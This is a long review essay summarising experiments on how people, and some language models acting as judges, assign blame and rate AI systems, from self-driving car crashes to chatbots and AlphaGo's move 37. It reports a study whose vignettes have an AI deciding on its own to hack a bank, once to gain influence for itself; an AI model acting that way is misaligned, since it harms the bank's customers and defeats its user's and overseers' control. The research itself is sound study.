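The first experiment also shows how easily bias can affect judgments of fault. Some judges read about a human driver called Brad, Bonnie or DeShawn. They put 39% of the fault on Brad's taxi, 43% on DeShawn's and 47% on Bonnie's. Bonnie's figure was not reliably different from the self-driving car's 52%. The difference between Brad's and Bonnie's averages was too small to be sure of, but judges were clearly more likely to put at least half the fault on Bonnie's taxi (60%) than on Brad's (43%), even though she had no better way of avoiding the glare than he did.

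Members of the public show a similar mixture. Peng Liu and Yong Du ran four experiments in which people judged crashes caused by automation or by a human driver. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* reports that participants blamed the automation more and thought its victims should receive more compensation. They also judged its crashes to be more severe, whether someone was injured or killed, according to the Society for Risk Analysis. A stricter standard for the car might justify more blame, but it can't make a death more serious. Liu's team suggests that negative feelings about automation explain these judgments. In an earlier study, 300 people had more trust and fewer negative feelings after riding in a partly automated car.

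*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* hints at how high the standard is. In its first study, 198 people read six stories in which either a human or a machine driver made a mistake and crashed. Participants blamed the machine more than the human in both simple and complex situations, but they blamed both less when the situation was complex. If they had been comparing the machine with a flawless driver, difficulty should not have reduced their blame. They seem to have allowed for what the machine could realistically have done, which is closer to using the best-available baseline than to demanding perfection. The result doesn't explain why participants still blamed the machine more.

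### How safe a machine has to be

Surveys about acceptable risk seem to show that people demand something close to perfection. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) surveyed 499 people in China. Some rated how acceptable various levels of risk were for human drivers, and others rated the same levels for self-driving cars. The researchers compared the risks that equal shares of the two groups accepted, and calculated that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half the participants wanted self-driving cars to be at least a hundred times as safe as current traffic.

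Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, combined the Chinese data with a new survey of 549 people in South Korea. The Koreans wanted self-driving cars to be about five and a half times as safe as human-driven ones, measured by deaths. But participants also wanted human drivers to be much safer than they are. Half the Chinese participants would have accepted human-driven cars only if they were about 90 times as safe as current traffic. Much of the apparent demand for perfection is therefore a dislike of road deaths in general. The extra demand on machines is smaller, a factor of four or five.

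Liu and colleagues ran three further experiments to find out why people make that extra demand. They told 292 Chinese students about either a taxi driver or a self-driving car, each as safe as human drivers are on average. On a ten-point scale, students felt more fear and dread about the self-driving car (6.3 against 4.0), trusted it less (5.4 against 6.4) and found its risks less acceptable (4.7 against 5.4). Lower trust accounted statistically for the lower acceptance, but fear and dread did not. A study of 273 Korean students gave the same result, although fear did help to explain why they were less willing to ride in the car.

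In the last experiment, another 120 Koreans read about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. They found its risks just as acceptable as those of an ordinary taxi, but still felt more fear and dread about it. So fear alone can't explain which risks people find acceptable.

Lower trust doesn't necessarily mean a higher standard either. All the students read that the car was as safe as an average driver, but some may not have believed it. Someone who thinks the car is more dangerous than that can hold it to the same standard as a taxi driver and still reject it.

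People may also demand a lot from self-driving cars because they think highly of their own driving. For the first study in *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) surveyed 1,745 Americans. The median participant believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The more safely people thought they drove, the safer they wanted the car to be, and this belief about their driving predicted their demands better than age or gender did.

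People who do this are comparing the car with a human driver whose ability they overestimate. Participants who answered about a human driver from a ride-sharing company also wanted someone much safer than average. They were more willing to accept the human than an equally safe self-driving car, but the difference was reliable only for drivers and cars at least 75% safer than average. Shariff and colleagues attribute this remaining gap to a general reluctance to rely on algorithms.

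Professionals can be stricter with machines too, at least in one hospital. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, describe how a Copenhagen radiology department introduced software to detect arthritis in knee X-rays. The software got its first patient wrong, and the team was surprised by how sceptical they became. At a morning meeting, staff were willing to accept errors in 11.3% of cases from human readers but only 6.8% from AI. The limit for human readers was close to their actual error rate, which is about 10% to 14% when they are compared with experts, but the limit for AI was about half the software's actual rate of 13%.

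An acceptable error rate of 6.8% is strict but far from perfect. Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that mistrust or fear of unfamiliar errors may explain the difference, and that people more readily forgive colleagues they like. The poll was informal and included only 44 people, some of them secretaries and administrators. Everyone answered the question about humans first, which may have encouraged them to give a different number for the AI.

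Patients may care less about who makes the decision. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, people with an eye disease ranked different ways of deciding whether they needed more treatment. The error rate and whether there was a second check mattered much more to them than whether a human or an AI decided, and it made almost no difference whether the second checker was human. Some participants wrote that AI should not be used at all, but the rankings did not show a general objection to using it. A separate standard for machines may become less important when people have to weigh accuracy directly against who decides.

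Of these findings, the judges' verdicts on fault best fit the idea that people hold machines to a higher standard, but bias could also explain them. Dislike of machines better explains the larger awards and harsher severity ratings. No study included a question about what people thought the machine could have done instead. Without that information, a researcher can't show that people compared the machine's action with the best one available.

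### The best move an overseer can see

An overseer who wants to compare an AI with the best it could have done can consider only the alternatives they know about. Knox and colleagues assume that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, but acknowledge that this will be less true where people have less expertise.

They mention Go and chess as games where regret and total reward give different answers. The only reward comes at the end, so someone who added up rewards couldn't tell a good move in the middle of the game from a bad one. Judging a move requires estimating its chance of leading to a win and comparing that chance with those of the other possible moves.

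In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played a match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. On move 37 of the second game, it played a move that professionals would hardly ever have chosen. Expert commentators were baffled, and one thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated about a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. AlphaGo won the game, and experts came to regard the move as brilliant.

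The table shows how an expert's judgment can go wrong in such a case, using invented chances of winning.

| | What the expert believes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| The usual move | 50% | 50% |
| The strange move | 40% | 55% |
| Regret of the strange move | 10 points | 0 |

The expert is using the best-available baseline correctly but has misjudged the moves. If a developer trained the program on this expert's verdicts, it would learn to play the usual move, and its chance of winning would fall by five percentage points. AlphaGo improved by playing against itself and learning from who won, so it could discover moves that experts would have rejected.

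An overseer can also be too lenient. Suppose the head of engineering knows of no method better than the database agent's usual one, worth 75. She will give the migration −5 instead of −20, because she doesn't know that work worth 90 was possible. As an AI system becomes more capable than its overseers, both kinds of error should become more common, with overseers rejecting good actions they don't understand and accepting poor ones because they can't think of anything better.

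Chess players can get help with this problem from programs called engines, which are now far stronger than any human. Players use them to review their games, and even a beginner can use one to find a grandmaster's mistakes. The engine estimates the value of the position after the best move and after the move played, then reports the difference in hundredths of a pawn. If White would have been ahead by 0.8 pawns after the best move but is ahead by 0.3 after the actual move, the difference is 50. This difference is the move's regret, calculated from the engine's estimates.

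But an engine can compare a move only with the best one it has found, and a longer search may find a better one. If it reviews its own move with the same search that produced it, it will normally report no loss. Someone who oversees the strongest system in a field therefore has no stronger system to compare it with, and can't get an independent baseline from the system itself.

Outside games, another AI can sometimes show people what they have missed. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries, and the critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. Two years later, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, did the same for computer code. For code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. People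 working with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone, and caught about as many real bugs.

A critique that points out a flaw changes what the reviewer compares the work with. A reviewer who was happy with some code may mark it down after learning of a bug, because they now know a better version was possible. Such critiques work well when a flaw is easier to check than to find. This is often true of code, since the reviewer can run the program and see whether it fails.

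Move 37 presented the opposite problem, because the commentators needed help to see that a strange move was good. A list of objections would only have confirmed their first impression. To change their minds, a critic would have had to show them how the game was likely to continue, and they would have had to be strong enough players to follow.

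## The view that overseers judge an AI by what it did, not by alternatives

The commentators in Seoul could not tell whether AlphaGo's move 37 was good, but anybody could see who won the game. Similarly, an overseer who doesn't know what else an AI could have done can still judge it by the part it played in events and how they turned out. On this view, the head of engineering judges the migration by its results, without comparing them with what the old server, a competent engineer or a better method would have delivered.

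People probably judge machines this way more than they judge each other. An overseer can imagine being in a colleague's place much more easily than in a database agent's. Many people also think that a machine, like a thermostat, simply carries out its program. If the AI seems to have had no choice, an overseer can judge only what it did.

If this view is right, overseers should reach the same verdict when the AI's options change but its conduct and the result stay the same.

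### A late commute with two drivers

Tsirtsis and colleagues' shared-driving experiment comes close to testing this. A woman called Jane and an AI drive across a small grid of streets, trying to reach her workplace before time runs out. Jane knows which roads are closed, the AI knows where traffic is jammed, and neither knows about accidents in advance. One of them starts driving, and at some point the AI asks Jane who should drive the rest of the way. Control doesn't change again after she answers.

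The 50 participants watched 16 trips, all of which failed, and rated from 0 to 100 how responsible Jane and the AI each were. The trips formed eight pairs. In each pair, the car followed the same route and Jane made the same decision, but a spot on a road the car never took was jammed in one version and clear in the other. When that spot was clear, the opposite decision would have got them there on time. The researchers flipped one of the two maps so that participants would not recognise the pair.

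On average, participants held Jane 6.5 points more responsible when the other decision would have saved the trip, whereas someone who judged her purely by what happened would have given her the same rating in both cases. The difference is small and uncertain, with a 95% interval from just below zero to almost 14. Her ratings also rose when she had made the worse choice given what she knew at the time, while the AI's average stayed the same.

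The researchers then compared two formulas for predicting the ratings, one based only on how long each driver had been in control and one based on what would have happened if the driver had acted differently. For Jane, the second formula combined the chance that the opposite decision would have worked with how likely she was to have made it. For the AI, it used the chance of arriving on time if the AI had not helped at all, plus a term that gave the AI more responsibility when Jane had less. The table shows the correlation between each formula's predictions and the average ratings, where 1 is perfect.

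| Whose responsibility | Time in control | What would have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Jane's | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| The AI's | 0.96 | 0.64 |

This is the best evidence that people consider alternatives when they judge a human but not when they judge an AI. It is weaker than the table suggests. The AI's average ratings hardly varied between trips, so the 0.96 describes small differences. Many participants also seem to have judged Jane by what she did. When the researchers fitted six formulas to each person's ratings of her, time in control fit best for 21 of the 50 participants, more than any other formula.

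Time in control could fit the ratings well even if participants considered alternatives. A driver who spends longer at the wheel passes more junctions and has more chances to go another way. So a participant who thought "it should have turned off earlier" would also give higher ratings to an AI that had driven further.

### Who told whom to rob the bank

Time in control measures how much an AI did, but María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado, in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, kept the AI's action the same and varied who had decided on it. In their basic story, a user called Henry Brown asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly". The AI decides by itself to hack hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank, causing millions of dollars in losses.

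In the first study, 50 participants blamed the AI more than Henry (78 versus 45 out of 100) and saw it as more of a cause (80 versus 42). They also rated how likely the loss would have been without each one's contribution (the absence baseline), with averages of 16 for the AI and 38 for Henry. These results fit the idea that people blame whoever made the bigger difference.

Four more studies, each with about 160 people, varied the story. In one, Henry either ordered the AI to break into the bank, asked only for money, or asked for nothing. In the last version, he only mentioned wanting to fund a political campaign, and the AI decided to acquire money to increase its own influence. In another study, the AI gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking. A third added the AI's developer. When Henry ordered the hack, the developer had found in testing that the AI could attack banks but released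 it anyway to beat competitors. When Henry asked only for money, the developer had not tested the AI properly, and Henry went grocery shopping while the AI worked.

| Version of the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for Henry | Likelihood of the loss without the AI | Likelihood of the loss without Henry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry orders the hack, the AI does it | 47 | 87 | 22 | 24 |
| Henry asks for money, the AI chooses to hack | 74 | 50 | 19 | 41 |
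| The AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 73 | 49 | 29 | 48 |
| The AI orders the hack, Henry does it | 57 | 87 | 31 | 29 |
| The AI asks for money, Henry chooses to hack | 26 | 94 | 46 | 23 |
| Henry orders the hack, with a developer | 49 | 88 | 24 | 59 |
| Henry asks for money, with a developer | 68 | 36 | 19 | 57 |

The absence baseline can't explain the difference between the first two rows. In both, participants thought the loss about equally unlikely without the AI, yet they blamed the AI much more when the crime was its own choice. A judgment based only on what the AI did can't explain the difference either, because the AI carried out the same hack with the same losses in both rows. Participants cared about who had made the decision. Letting the AI choose its goal as well, in the third row, made no further difference.

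Participants gave Henry 87 for blame when he hacked the bank on the AI's orders, but gave the AI only 47 when it hacked the bank on his. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as freer to depart from instructions. If so, participants considered what both could have done instead, and blamed Henry partly because he could have refused and the AI less because they doubted that it could.

The absence question is a limited test because there is no hack without the hacker, so the ratings for whoever did the hacking are always low and have little room to vary. When the AI only gave instructions, however, its blame fell from 57 to 26 as the estimated likelihood of the loss without it rose from 31 to 46. In the versions with a developer, Henry's blame differed by more than 50 points while the estimated likelihood of the loss without him stayed about the same. Blame can therefore change without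 a matching change in the absence ratings, for people as well as for machines.

Adding the developer mainly reduced the blame participants gave Henry. In the version where the AI chose to hack, Henry's blame fell from 50 to 36, while the AI's did not reliably change. Participants blamed the developer heavily in both versions (78 and 82). Another study described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Henry's blame then fell to 28, although his actions were the same.

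The studies show that the absence baseline is a poor guide to blame, but they don't test the other baselines. None included a question about the AI refusing, finding a lawful way to earn the money, or behaving as a human assistant would have. In the first study, about 20% of participants' own explanations referred to autonomy, meaning that an agent made its own decision without another's control. Someone who gives that reason may well be thinking that the AI could have decided differently.

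### Harm and intention

If people judge a machine by what it did, the harm it caused should count for a lot and its intentions for little. *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 5,904 Americans, using dozens of stories in which a human or a machine did the same thing. The earlier claim about outcomes and intentions comes from this work.

Participants rated how wrong, harmful and intentional each action was, and the researchers put the answers on scales from 0 to 1. They then fitted this formula separately for machines and humans:

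wrongness = constant + b₁ × harm + b₂ × intention + b₃ × harm × intention

| | b₁ (harm) | b₂ (intention) | b₃ (harm × intention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0.345 | −0.168 | 0.303 |
| Humans | 0.182 | −0.163 | 0.513 |

When an action is purely accidental (zero intention), moving from no harm to extreme harm raises its judged wrongness by 0.35 for a machine but only 0.18 for a human. When it is fully intentional, the increase is 0.65 for a machine and 0.70 for a human. People therefore excuse accidental harm less in machines than in humans, but judge deliberate harm much the same in both. Intention also matters more when people judge humans. When the harm is extreme, a deliberate act is rated 0.35 more wrong than an accident for a human, and about 0.14 more wrong for a machine.

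The difference between judging machines by outcomes and humans by intentions is thus one of degree. Harm alone accounted for more than 40% of the variation in how wrong people judged actions to be, for both humans and machines. People sometimes judged the human more harshly, as in stories about biased hiring and university admissions. Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge that their formula rests on what they call a heroic assumption. Changing the actor from a human to a machine changes how harmful and intentional an action seems, so the formula can't cleanly separate these ratings from the effect of the actor.

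*Why people judge humans differently from machines*, which reports a later experiment with 625 people in Britain, found the same pattern with smaller effects. Participants read nine stories about "Alice", who was either a human or a machine. The researchers varied whether they described the machine as able to plan and act, and whether they described it as able to feel. In accidents, harm had a weight of 0.38 in judgments of a machine described as unable to plan, 0.22 for one described as able to, and 0.20 for a human. Intention also counted for more when the machine was described as able to plan. Describing it as able to feel made no reliable difference. If people judge simple machines by results because they don't think of them as choosing, they may do so less with AI agents that write out a plan before they start.

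People's judgments of blame follow a different pattern from their judgments of wrongness. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three studies with 1,153 people about harmful decisions by AI systems. When a decision seemed more harmful or less fair, participants blamed the system's designers and users more, but this had little or no effect on how much they blamed the AI. When a system gave someone's race or gender as its reason, participants blamed its developers and users more but did not blame the system more. Blame of the AI depended on whether participants thought blaming a machine made sense, and those who did blamed it as much as they blamed the people involved.

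The two sets of findings are compatible because an action can be wrong even if its agent isn't a suitable target for blame. A reviewer might rate a harmful decision as worse but direct the extra blame at the company. So the outcome may help predict how an overseer will rate an AI's action, but it is much less useful for predicting whether the overseer will hold the AI responsible.

### Comparisons that outcome judgments may hide

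Defenders of the other views can reply that these experiments gave people little reason to think about what the AI should have done instead. The matched pairs in the shared-driving experiment varied what would have happened if Jane had decided differently, but none varied what would have happened if the AI had turned left instead of right. The AI also tended to take the shortest route it had information about, so its actions rarely called for a better alternative. A fairer test would show participants the same slow route twice, once when the AI had found no other route and once when it had found a quicker one but not taken it. If the AI's ratings stayed the same, that would strongly support the view that people ignore its alternatives.

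Judgments that seem to depend only on results may also include an unstated comparison. In some of the stories in *How Humans Judge Machines*, a car crashes because a tree falls or a person jumps into the road. Participants saw these crashes as more intentional when a machine was driving. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people see such an accident as an error if the driver is a machine and as a misfortune if the driver is human. Calling something an error requires some idea of the correct action, so these participants may have been comparing the car with one that worked properly.

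In another story, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. The human or machine in charge can save half of them for certain, or try to save everyone with a 50% chance of success. The attempt to save everyone is made, and it fails. This is one of the cases in which people tended to think that the human had done right and the machine had done wrong. Readers know from the story that half the town could have been saved, so they may be comparing the machine with the best choice in hindsight while excusing the human for a brave gamble, even though their verdict looks like a judgment by outcome.

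Even the word "harm" usually implies a comparison. Losing a database for an afternoon harms customers because they would normally have had access to it, and Jane's car is late only because there was a deadline.

That reply does not fully refute the view. An overseer who counts the hours of lost service is comparing the afternoon with normal service, not with what the agent could have done. She would give the same mark to an agent that had ignored a better method and to one that had none. The dispute is therefore about whether a verdict changes when only the AI's options change. In one earlier study, people blamed a machine driver less for a crash in a complex situation than in a simple one, which suggests that it does. But complexity may have changed other things too, such as how surprising the crash seemed, so a comparison of two cases that differed only in the AI's options would be more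 convincing.

### When a language model is the judge

Human overseers are starting to give some of this work to language models, which can grade answers, review other agents' work and help assess employees. In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues tested whether three OpenAI models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4) assign responsibility as people do.

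The models judged pairs of contestants trying to lift a box together. Each contestant had a strength, which was the most force they could produce, and put in some percentage of it as effort:

force = strength × effort

The pair succeeded if their combined force was at least the weight of the box. Suppose the box weighs 8, and one contestant has a strength of 10 and makes a 30% effort, while the other has a strength of 5 and makes a 60% effort. Each produces a force of 3, so the lift fails. People blame the stronger contestant more, because they consider how hard each one tried and how much harder each could have tried. The language models blamed two such contestants about equally, because they based their judgments mainly on the force each produced.

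The same difference appeared when the models handed out bonuses. People rewarded effort, so they gave equal bonuses to a strong and a weak contestant who had tried equally hard, but GPT-4o and GPT-4 gave more to the stronger one.

*Actual or counterfactual?* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) extended the test of responsibility to ten models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. Force still best explained the judgments of most of the models. Larger models came closer to human judgments, and all ten date from 2024 or earlier, so the difference from humans may be smaller in the much more capable models that companies use now.

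These contestants were people, and the language models assigned them responsibility according to their contribution, much as participants in the shared-driving experiment did with the AI. A language model might therefore agree with human overseers about an AI agent but disagree with them about the agent's human colleague. To find out, someone would need to repeat the test with AI agents as the contestants.

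If people do weigh an agent's options, replacing human reviewers with a judge that goes by contribution would change which conduct gets criticised. For example, two agents might share the database job, with the more capable one leaving most of the checking to the other. If both complete the same amount of work and the job fails, the judge will treat them alike, but a human reviewer might blame the more capable one because it could easily have caught the mistake.

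A company could miss this problem if it checked its automated judge only on work that went well. The three OpenAI models' ratings correlated with people's at between 0.79 and 0.90 for successful lifts, but for failures, which are what incident reviews examine, the range was −0.11 to 0.46.

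## Whether believing a system more capable makes the verdict harsher

People who blame the stronger of two contestants for a failed lift must have some idea of how strong each one is. With an AI system, they rely on a belief about what it can do, which may be wrong. Two theories make opposite predictions about how that belief affects their judgment. According to contrast theory, people judge an experience by how far it differs from what they expected, so decent work from a system with a great reputation disappoints them. According to assimilation theory, people adjust what they perceive to fit what they expected, so the same reputation makes decent work look better than it is.

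Both effects can occur in the same person. Suppose an overseer looks at the database migration, worth 70, and her impression of it moves a fifth of the way towards what she expected:

perceived value = 70 + 0.2 × (expected value − 70)

| What she expected | How good the work seems to her | Verdict against her expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 68 | +8 |
| 90 | 74 | −16 |

When her expectation is higher, she thinks the work is better but is much less satisfied with it. Her answer will therefore support assimilation theory if a researcher asks how good the work was, and contrast theory if the researcher asks whether the agent did as well as it should have.

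### Blame after a crash

Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), psychologists at Cardiff University, looked for contrast in judgments of road accidents. Their paper, *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, proposes a "capability hypothesis", which says that people blame a machine more for failing at things they think machines do well, and likewise for humans, rather than holding machines to a higher standard across the board.

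In the first experiment, 206 people in Britain imagined being a passenger in six dangerous situations, such as a child running out from between parked cars. Half read that an "advanced autonomous computer system" was driving, and the other half read that an experienced human was. Both drivers had an impeccable safety record. Each situation had three versions, ending in a near miss, a collision without injuries or a collision with injuries.

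In five of the six situations, participants blamed the machine more than the human. In the sixth, which involved passengers who had just got off a bus, they blamed the human more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the other dangers appeared suddenly, so avoiding them depended on fast reactions, which people expect from machines. But a driver who sees a stopped bus can guess that someone may cross the road, which people expect humans to do better.

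The researchers thought of this explanation after seeing the results, so they tested it in a second experiment with 200 new participants. They wrote two versions of each of four situations, one with clear signs of danger and one with few.

| Situation | Clear signs of danger | Few signs of danger |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian stands at the kerb | The pedestrian faces the road, looks both ways and steps out | The pedestrian faces away from the road and steps backward into it |
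| Two people stand talking | They are quarrelling fiercely when one steps out | They are chatting pleasantly when one steps out |
| A large vehicle has stopped | People step out from in front of a bus | People step out from in front of a lorry |
| A child is at the kerb | The child faces the road and waves, and another child runs out from the far side | The child reads a book, and another child runs out from the far side |

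Participants blamed the human driver more when signs of danger were clear and the machine more when there were few signs, as the capability hypothesis predicts. The effect was small (F = 4.68, p = .032), accounting for about 2% of the variation in blame once other factors were set aside. The outcome had a larger effect on how participants compared the two drivers. They blamed the machine more after an accident but tended to blame the human more after a near miss.

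Neither experiment measured what participants thought machines or humans were good at, so the researchers inferred those beliefs. The first experiment did measure how much participants trusted self-driving cars in general, and this had almost no relation to how much they blamed the machine. If high expectations lead to harsher blame, people who trusted the technology should have been at least somewhat harsher, even though trusting a car isn't the same as thinking it has fast reactions.

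*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* provides evidence against the capability hypothesis. In its second study, 317 people judged crashes in simple, complex or novel situations. Complex situations required a driver to handle a lot of information quickly, which suits machines. Novel ones required improvisation, such as crossing the centre line illegally to get round a stationary vehicle, which suits humans. If the capability hypothesis were right, participants would have blamed machines more than humans in complex situations and less in novel ones, but they blamed machines more in both.

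Average blame per crash, for human and machine drivers together, was 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty reduced blame equally for both kinds of driver, but they reply that "difficulty" combines too many things, including visibility, traffic and how familiar the situation is, which may affect blame in different ways. The objection is reasonable, and they varied something more specific in their own experiment. However, a small effect in one experiment is not enough to establish the capability hypothesis.

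The 317 participants also expected more mistakes from machines than from humans, and rated identical situations as harder for a machine. So they blamed the machine more even though they expected less of it, which is the opposite of what contrast theory predicts. However, they gave their expectations after reading about five crashes, which may have influenced their answers. Among those who judged machines, people with more trust in self-driving cars assigned slightly more blame, as the theory predicts, but trust explained less than 3% of the variation.

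People may also have a standard for machines that doesn't depend on what they think machines can do now. Someone can believe that self-driving cars make more mistakes than people and still insist that the cars make fewer before they are allowed on the road. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 uses this kind of standard for products, which are defective if their safety is "not such as persons generally are entitled to expect". A court applying this test has to decide what people may fairly demand, which could be more or less than they actually expect.

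Such a standard would help explain why the trial judges that Rachlinski studied faulted the self-driving taxi more, despite similar accident rates. *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) found that people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for the same illegal manoeuvres, such as crossing a solid line to avoid a hazard. The standard would help explain this result too. The capability hypothesis alone would suggest more leniency towards the car, because deciding when to break a rule takes judgment, which people supposedly expect more from humans.

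*Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, a Korean study, is a more direct test because it tells its 6,200 mock judges how capable the car is. Some scenarios describe the self-driving car as better than a human at predicting and avoiding accidents, and others describe it as equally good. The researchers finished collecting data in March 2026 but had posted no results when they last updated the registration that month.

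### Ratings after using a system

Experiments with chatbots have directly varied how capable people believe the system is. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six language models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Participants first saw a page that named a model and scored its reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of them, described a better model than the one they would use for another third (the oversold group), and described a worse one for the rest (the undersold group). All participants then used their assigned model to create an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

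Before they began, the oversold group rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.79 in the undersold group. By the end, the oversold group's ratings had fallen and the undersold group's had risen, but a gap remained. This supports assimilation theory, though the researchers do not test in the main text whether the remaining gap could be due to chance.

The oversold group finished with the more favourable impression despite having the worse models, which makes the gap more striking. Two-thirds of that group used the weakest model in its family, while two-thirds of the undersold group used the strongest. Better models helped people produce better work, but how the model was described made no reliable difference to the quality of that work.

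The experiment also contains evidence of contrast. Participants who said the model had exceeded their expectations tended to raise their ratings, and those who said it had fallen short tended to lower them. A one-standard-deviation increase in how well the model met expectations went with a rise of about half a standard deviation in the rating. The quality of participants' work did not predict how their ratings changed. This is a correlation, and people who came to like the model for another reason may also have said that it exceeded their expectations. But the result suggests that overselling a model can give people a better impression of it and still leave them disappointed.

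An earlier experiment found that low expectations led to better ratings. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to plan a holiday with a chatbot. Unknown to participants, trained workers typed the chatbot's answers, without knowing how the researchers had described it. Some participants read that the chatbot was modelled on a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager", which suggests low competence, and others that it was modelled on a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive". The experiment had 140 participants, including some who saw no description. The table gives average ratings out of five.

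| | Low-competence description | High-competence description |
|---|---|---|
| Usability expected beforehand | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability afterwards | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Desire to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |

People whom the descriptions led to expect less from the chatbot rated it more highly after using it, although the workers gave both groups the same standard of service. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that users are less forgiving of mistakes by a system they expect to be competent. But on average, both groups found the chatbot more usable than they had expected, so the high-competence group was not disappointed on this measure, though it was less pleasantly surprised than the other group.

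The contrast effect appeared for competence but not for warmth. Participants were more willing to cooperate with a chatbot described as warm than with one described as cold (4.23 against 3.85), which fits assimilation. Khadpe and colleagues also showed the descriptions to 80 people who had not used the chatbot, and those people were less interested in trying it when the description suggested low competence (1.50 on average, against 2.95 for the competent-sounding descriptions).

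### Why the results conflict

The findings conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. The crash studies measured blame for a failure. A crash is obviously not good driving, so a good reputation can do little to improve how the driving looks. Morabito and colleagues measured how useful and intelligent a model seemed, which is much more open to interpretation. The Cardiff experiments offer some support for this explanation, since participants did not blame machines more than humans for a near miss.

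But Khadpe and colleagues also measured overall impressions and found a contrast effect, so the difference between blaming a system for a failure and rating it in general can't be the whole explanation.

Contrast may also require a large gap between expectation and experience. People would probably notice if a chatbot described as a toddler competently compared flights and hotels, but someone told that they are using GPT-5 when they are really using GPT-4 may see nothing in its answers to contradict the label. Khadpe and colleagues found some evidence for this in a second experiment, which compared five descriptions of increasing competence. Only the toddler stood out. People's intention to keep using the chatbot averaged 4.42 for the toddler and 3.35 for the trained professional, and there were no reliable differences among the four descriptions other than the toddler.

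Another possibility is that assimilation is stronger when quality is hard to judge. A person planning a trip can check whether the hotel has wifi, but there is no correct answer to whether an acronym is funny. Morabito and colleagues' results don't quite fit this, because their groups differed most in whether the model had met expectations on the acronym task, where quality was most a matter of taste. But that task always came last, so participants may just have had more time to notice the model's limits.

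If high expectations make failures look worse (contrast) and ordinary work look better (assimilation), a good reputation could help an AI system in satisfaction surveys and harm it in incident reviews. None of the experiments discussed here collected ratings of both quality and blame for the same piece of work. Researchers could do this by giving engineers a log of a database migration that either succeeds or fails. For each version, they would tell half the engineers that the agent is the best available and the other half that it is a cheap older model. Every engineer would rate the quality of the work and how much the agent was to blame for any problems.

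### Where beliefs about capability come from

People have expectations of an AI system before they use it. In Khadpe and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw no description of the chatbot expected almost as much usability (2.99) as those who read that it was like a professional. A system's name can also affect these expectations. Tesla states in its manual that its cars need constant supervision, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that the name "Autopilot" may have led drivers to rely on the system too much.

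Once people start using a system, they generalise from what they see. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of this across 79 kinds of task. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate.

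For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing one answer didn't change what people expected of the other. When it did, wrong answers had more influence than right ones. A statistical model trained on the participants' responses predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. For example, it predicted that people would probably not change their view of a language model's ability in chemistry if it answered an easy question about colours correctly, but would be more likely to if it got the question wrong.

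This makes sense for judging people, because someone who can't answer an easy question probably can't answer a hard one either. Vafa and colleagues liken it to how people judge one another's expertise, though they did not test whether people judge models and each other by the same rules. Language models don't always fit this pattern. Meta's Llama-2 70B worked out where a football player ended up after a series of position changes, then failed a nearly identical problem. It also solved an economics problem but got basic arithmetic wrong. Current models would rarely fail questions this easy, but people may still generalise from one answer to another in the same way.

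The researchers illustrate the danger with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may give it all three kinds of question. If there are equal numbers of each, it will get a third of them wrong, even though it is the more capable model. The first will get everything right because the user gives it only arithmetic.

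Vafa and colleagues found a hint of this in real models. Of the eight they tested, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when users would rely on a model that seemed more likely than not to be right. It matched them worst when users needed to be 99% sure, because its successes made people too confident about questions it would get wrong. But at that level, the eight models' scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392.

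An overseer who assumes that an AI able to solve hard problems can also solve easier ones may credit it with options it never had. If a system has just solved a hard calculus problem, its failure on an easier one looks careless. The overseer compares the failure with a correct answer they think the system could easily have given, and so judges it harshly for failing to do something it could not do.

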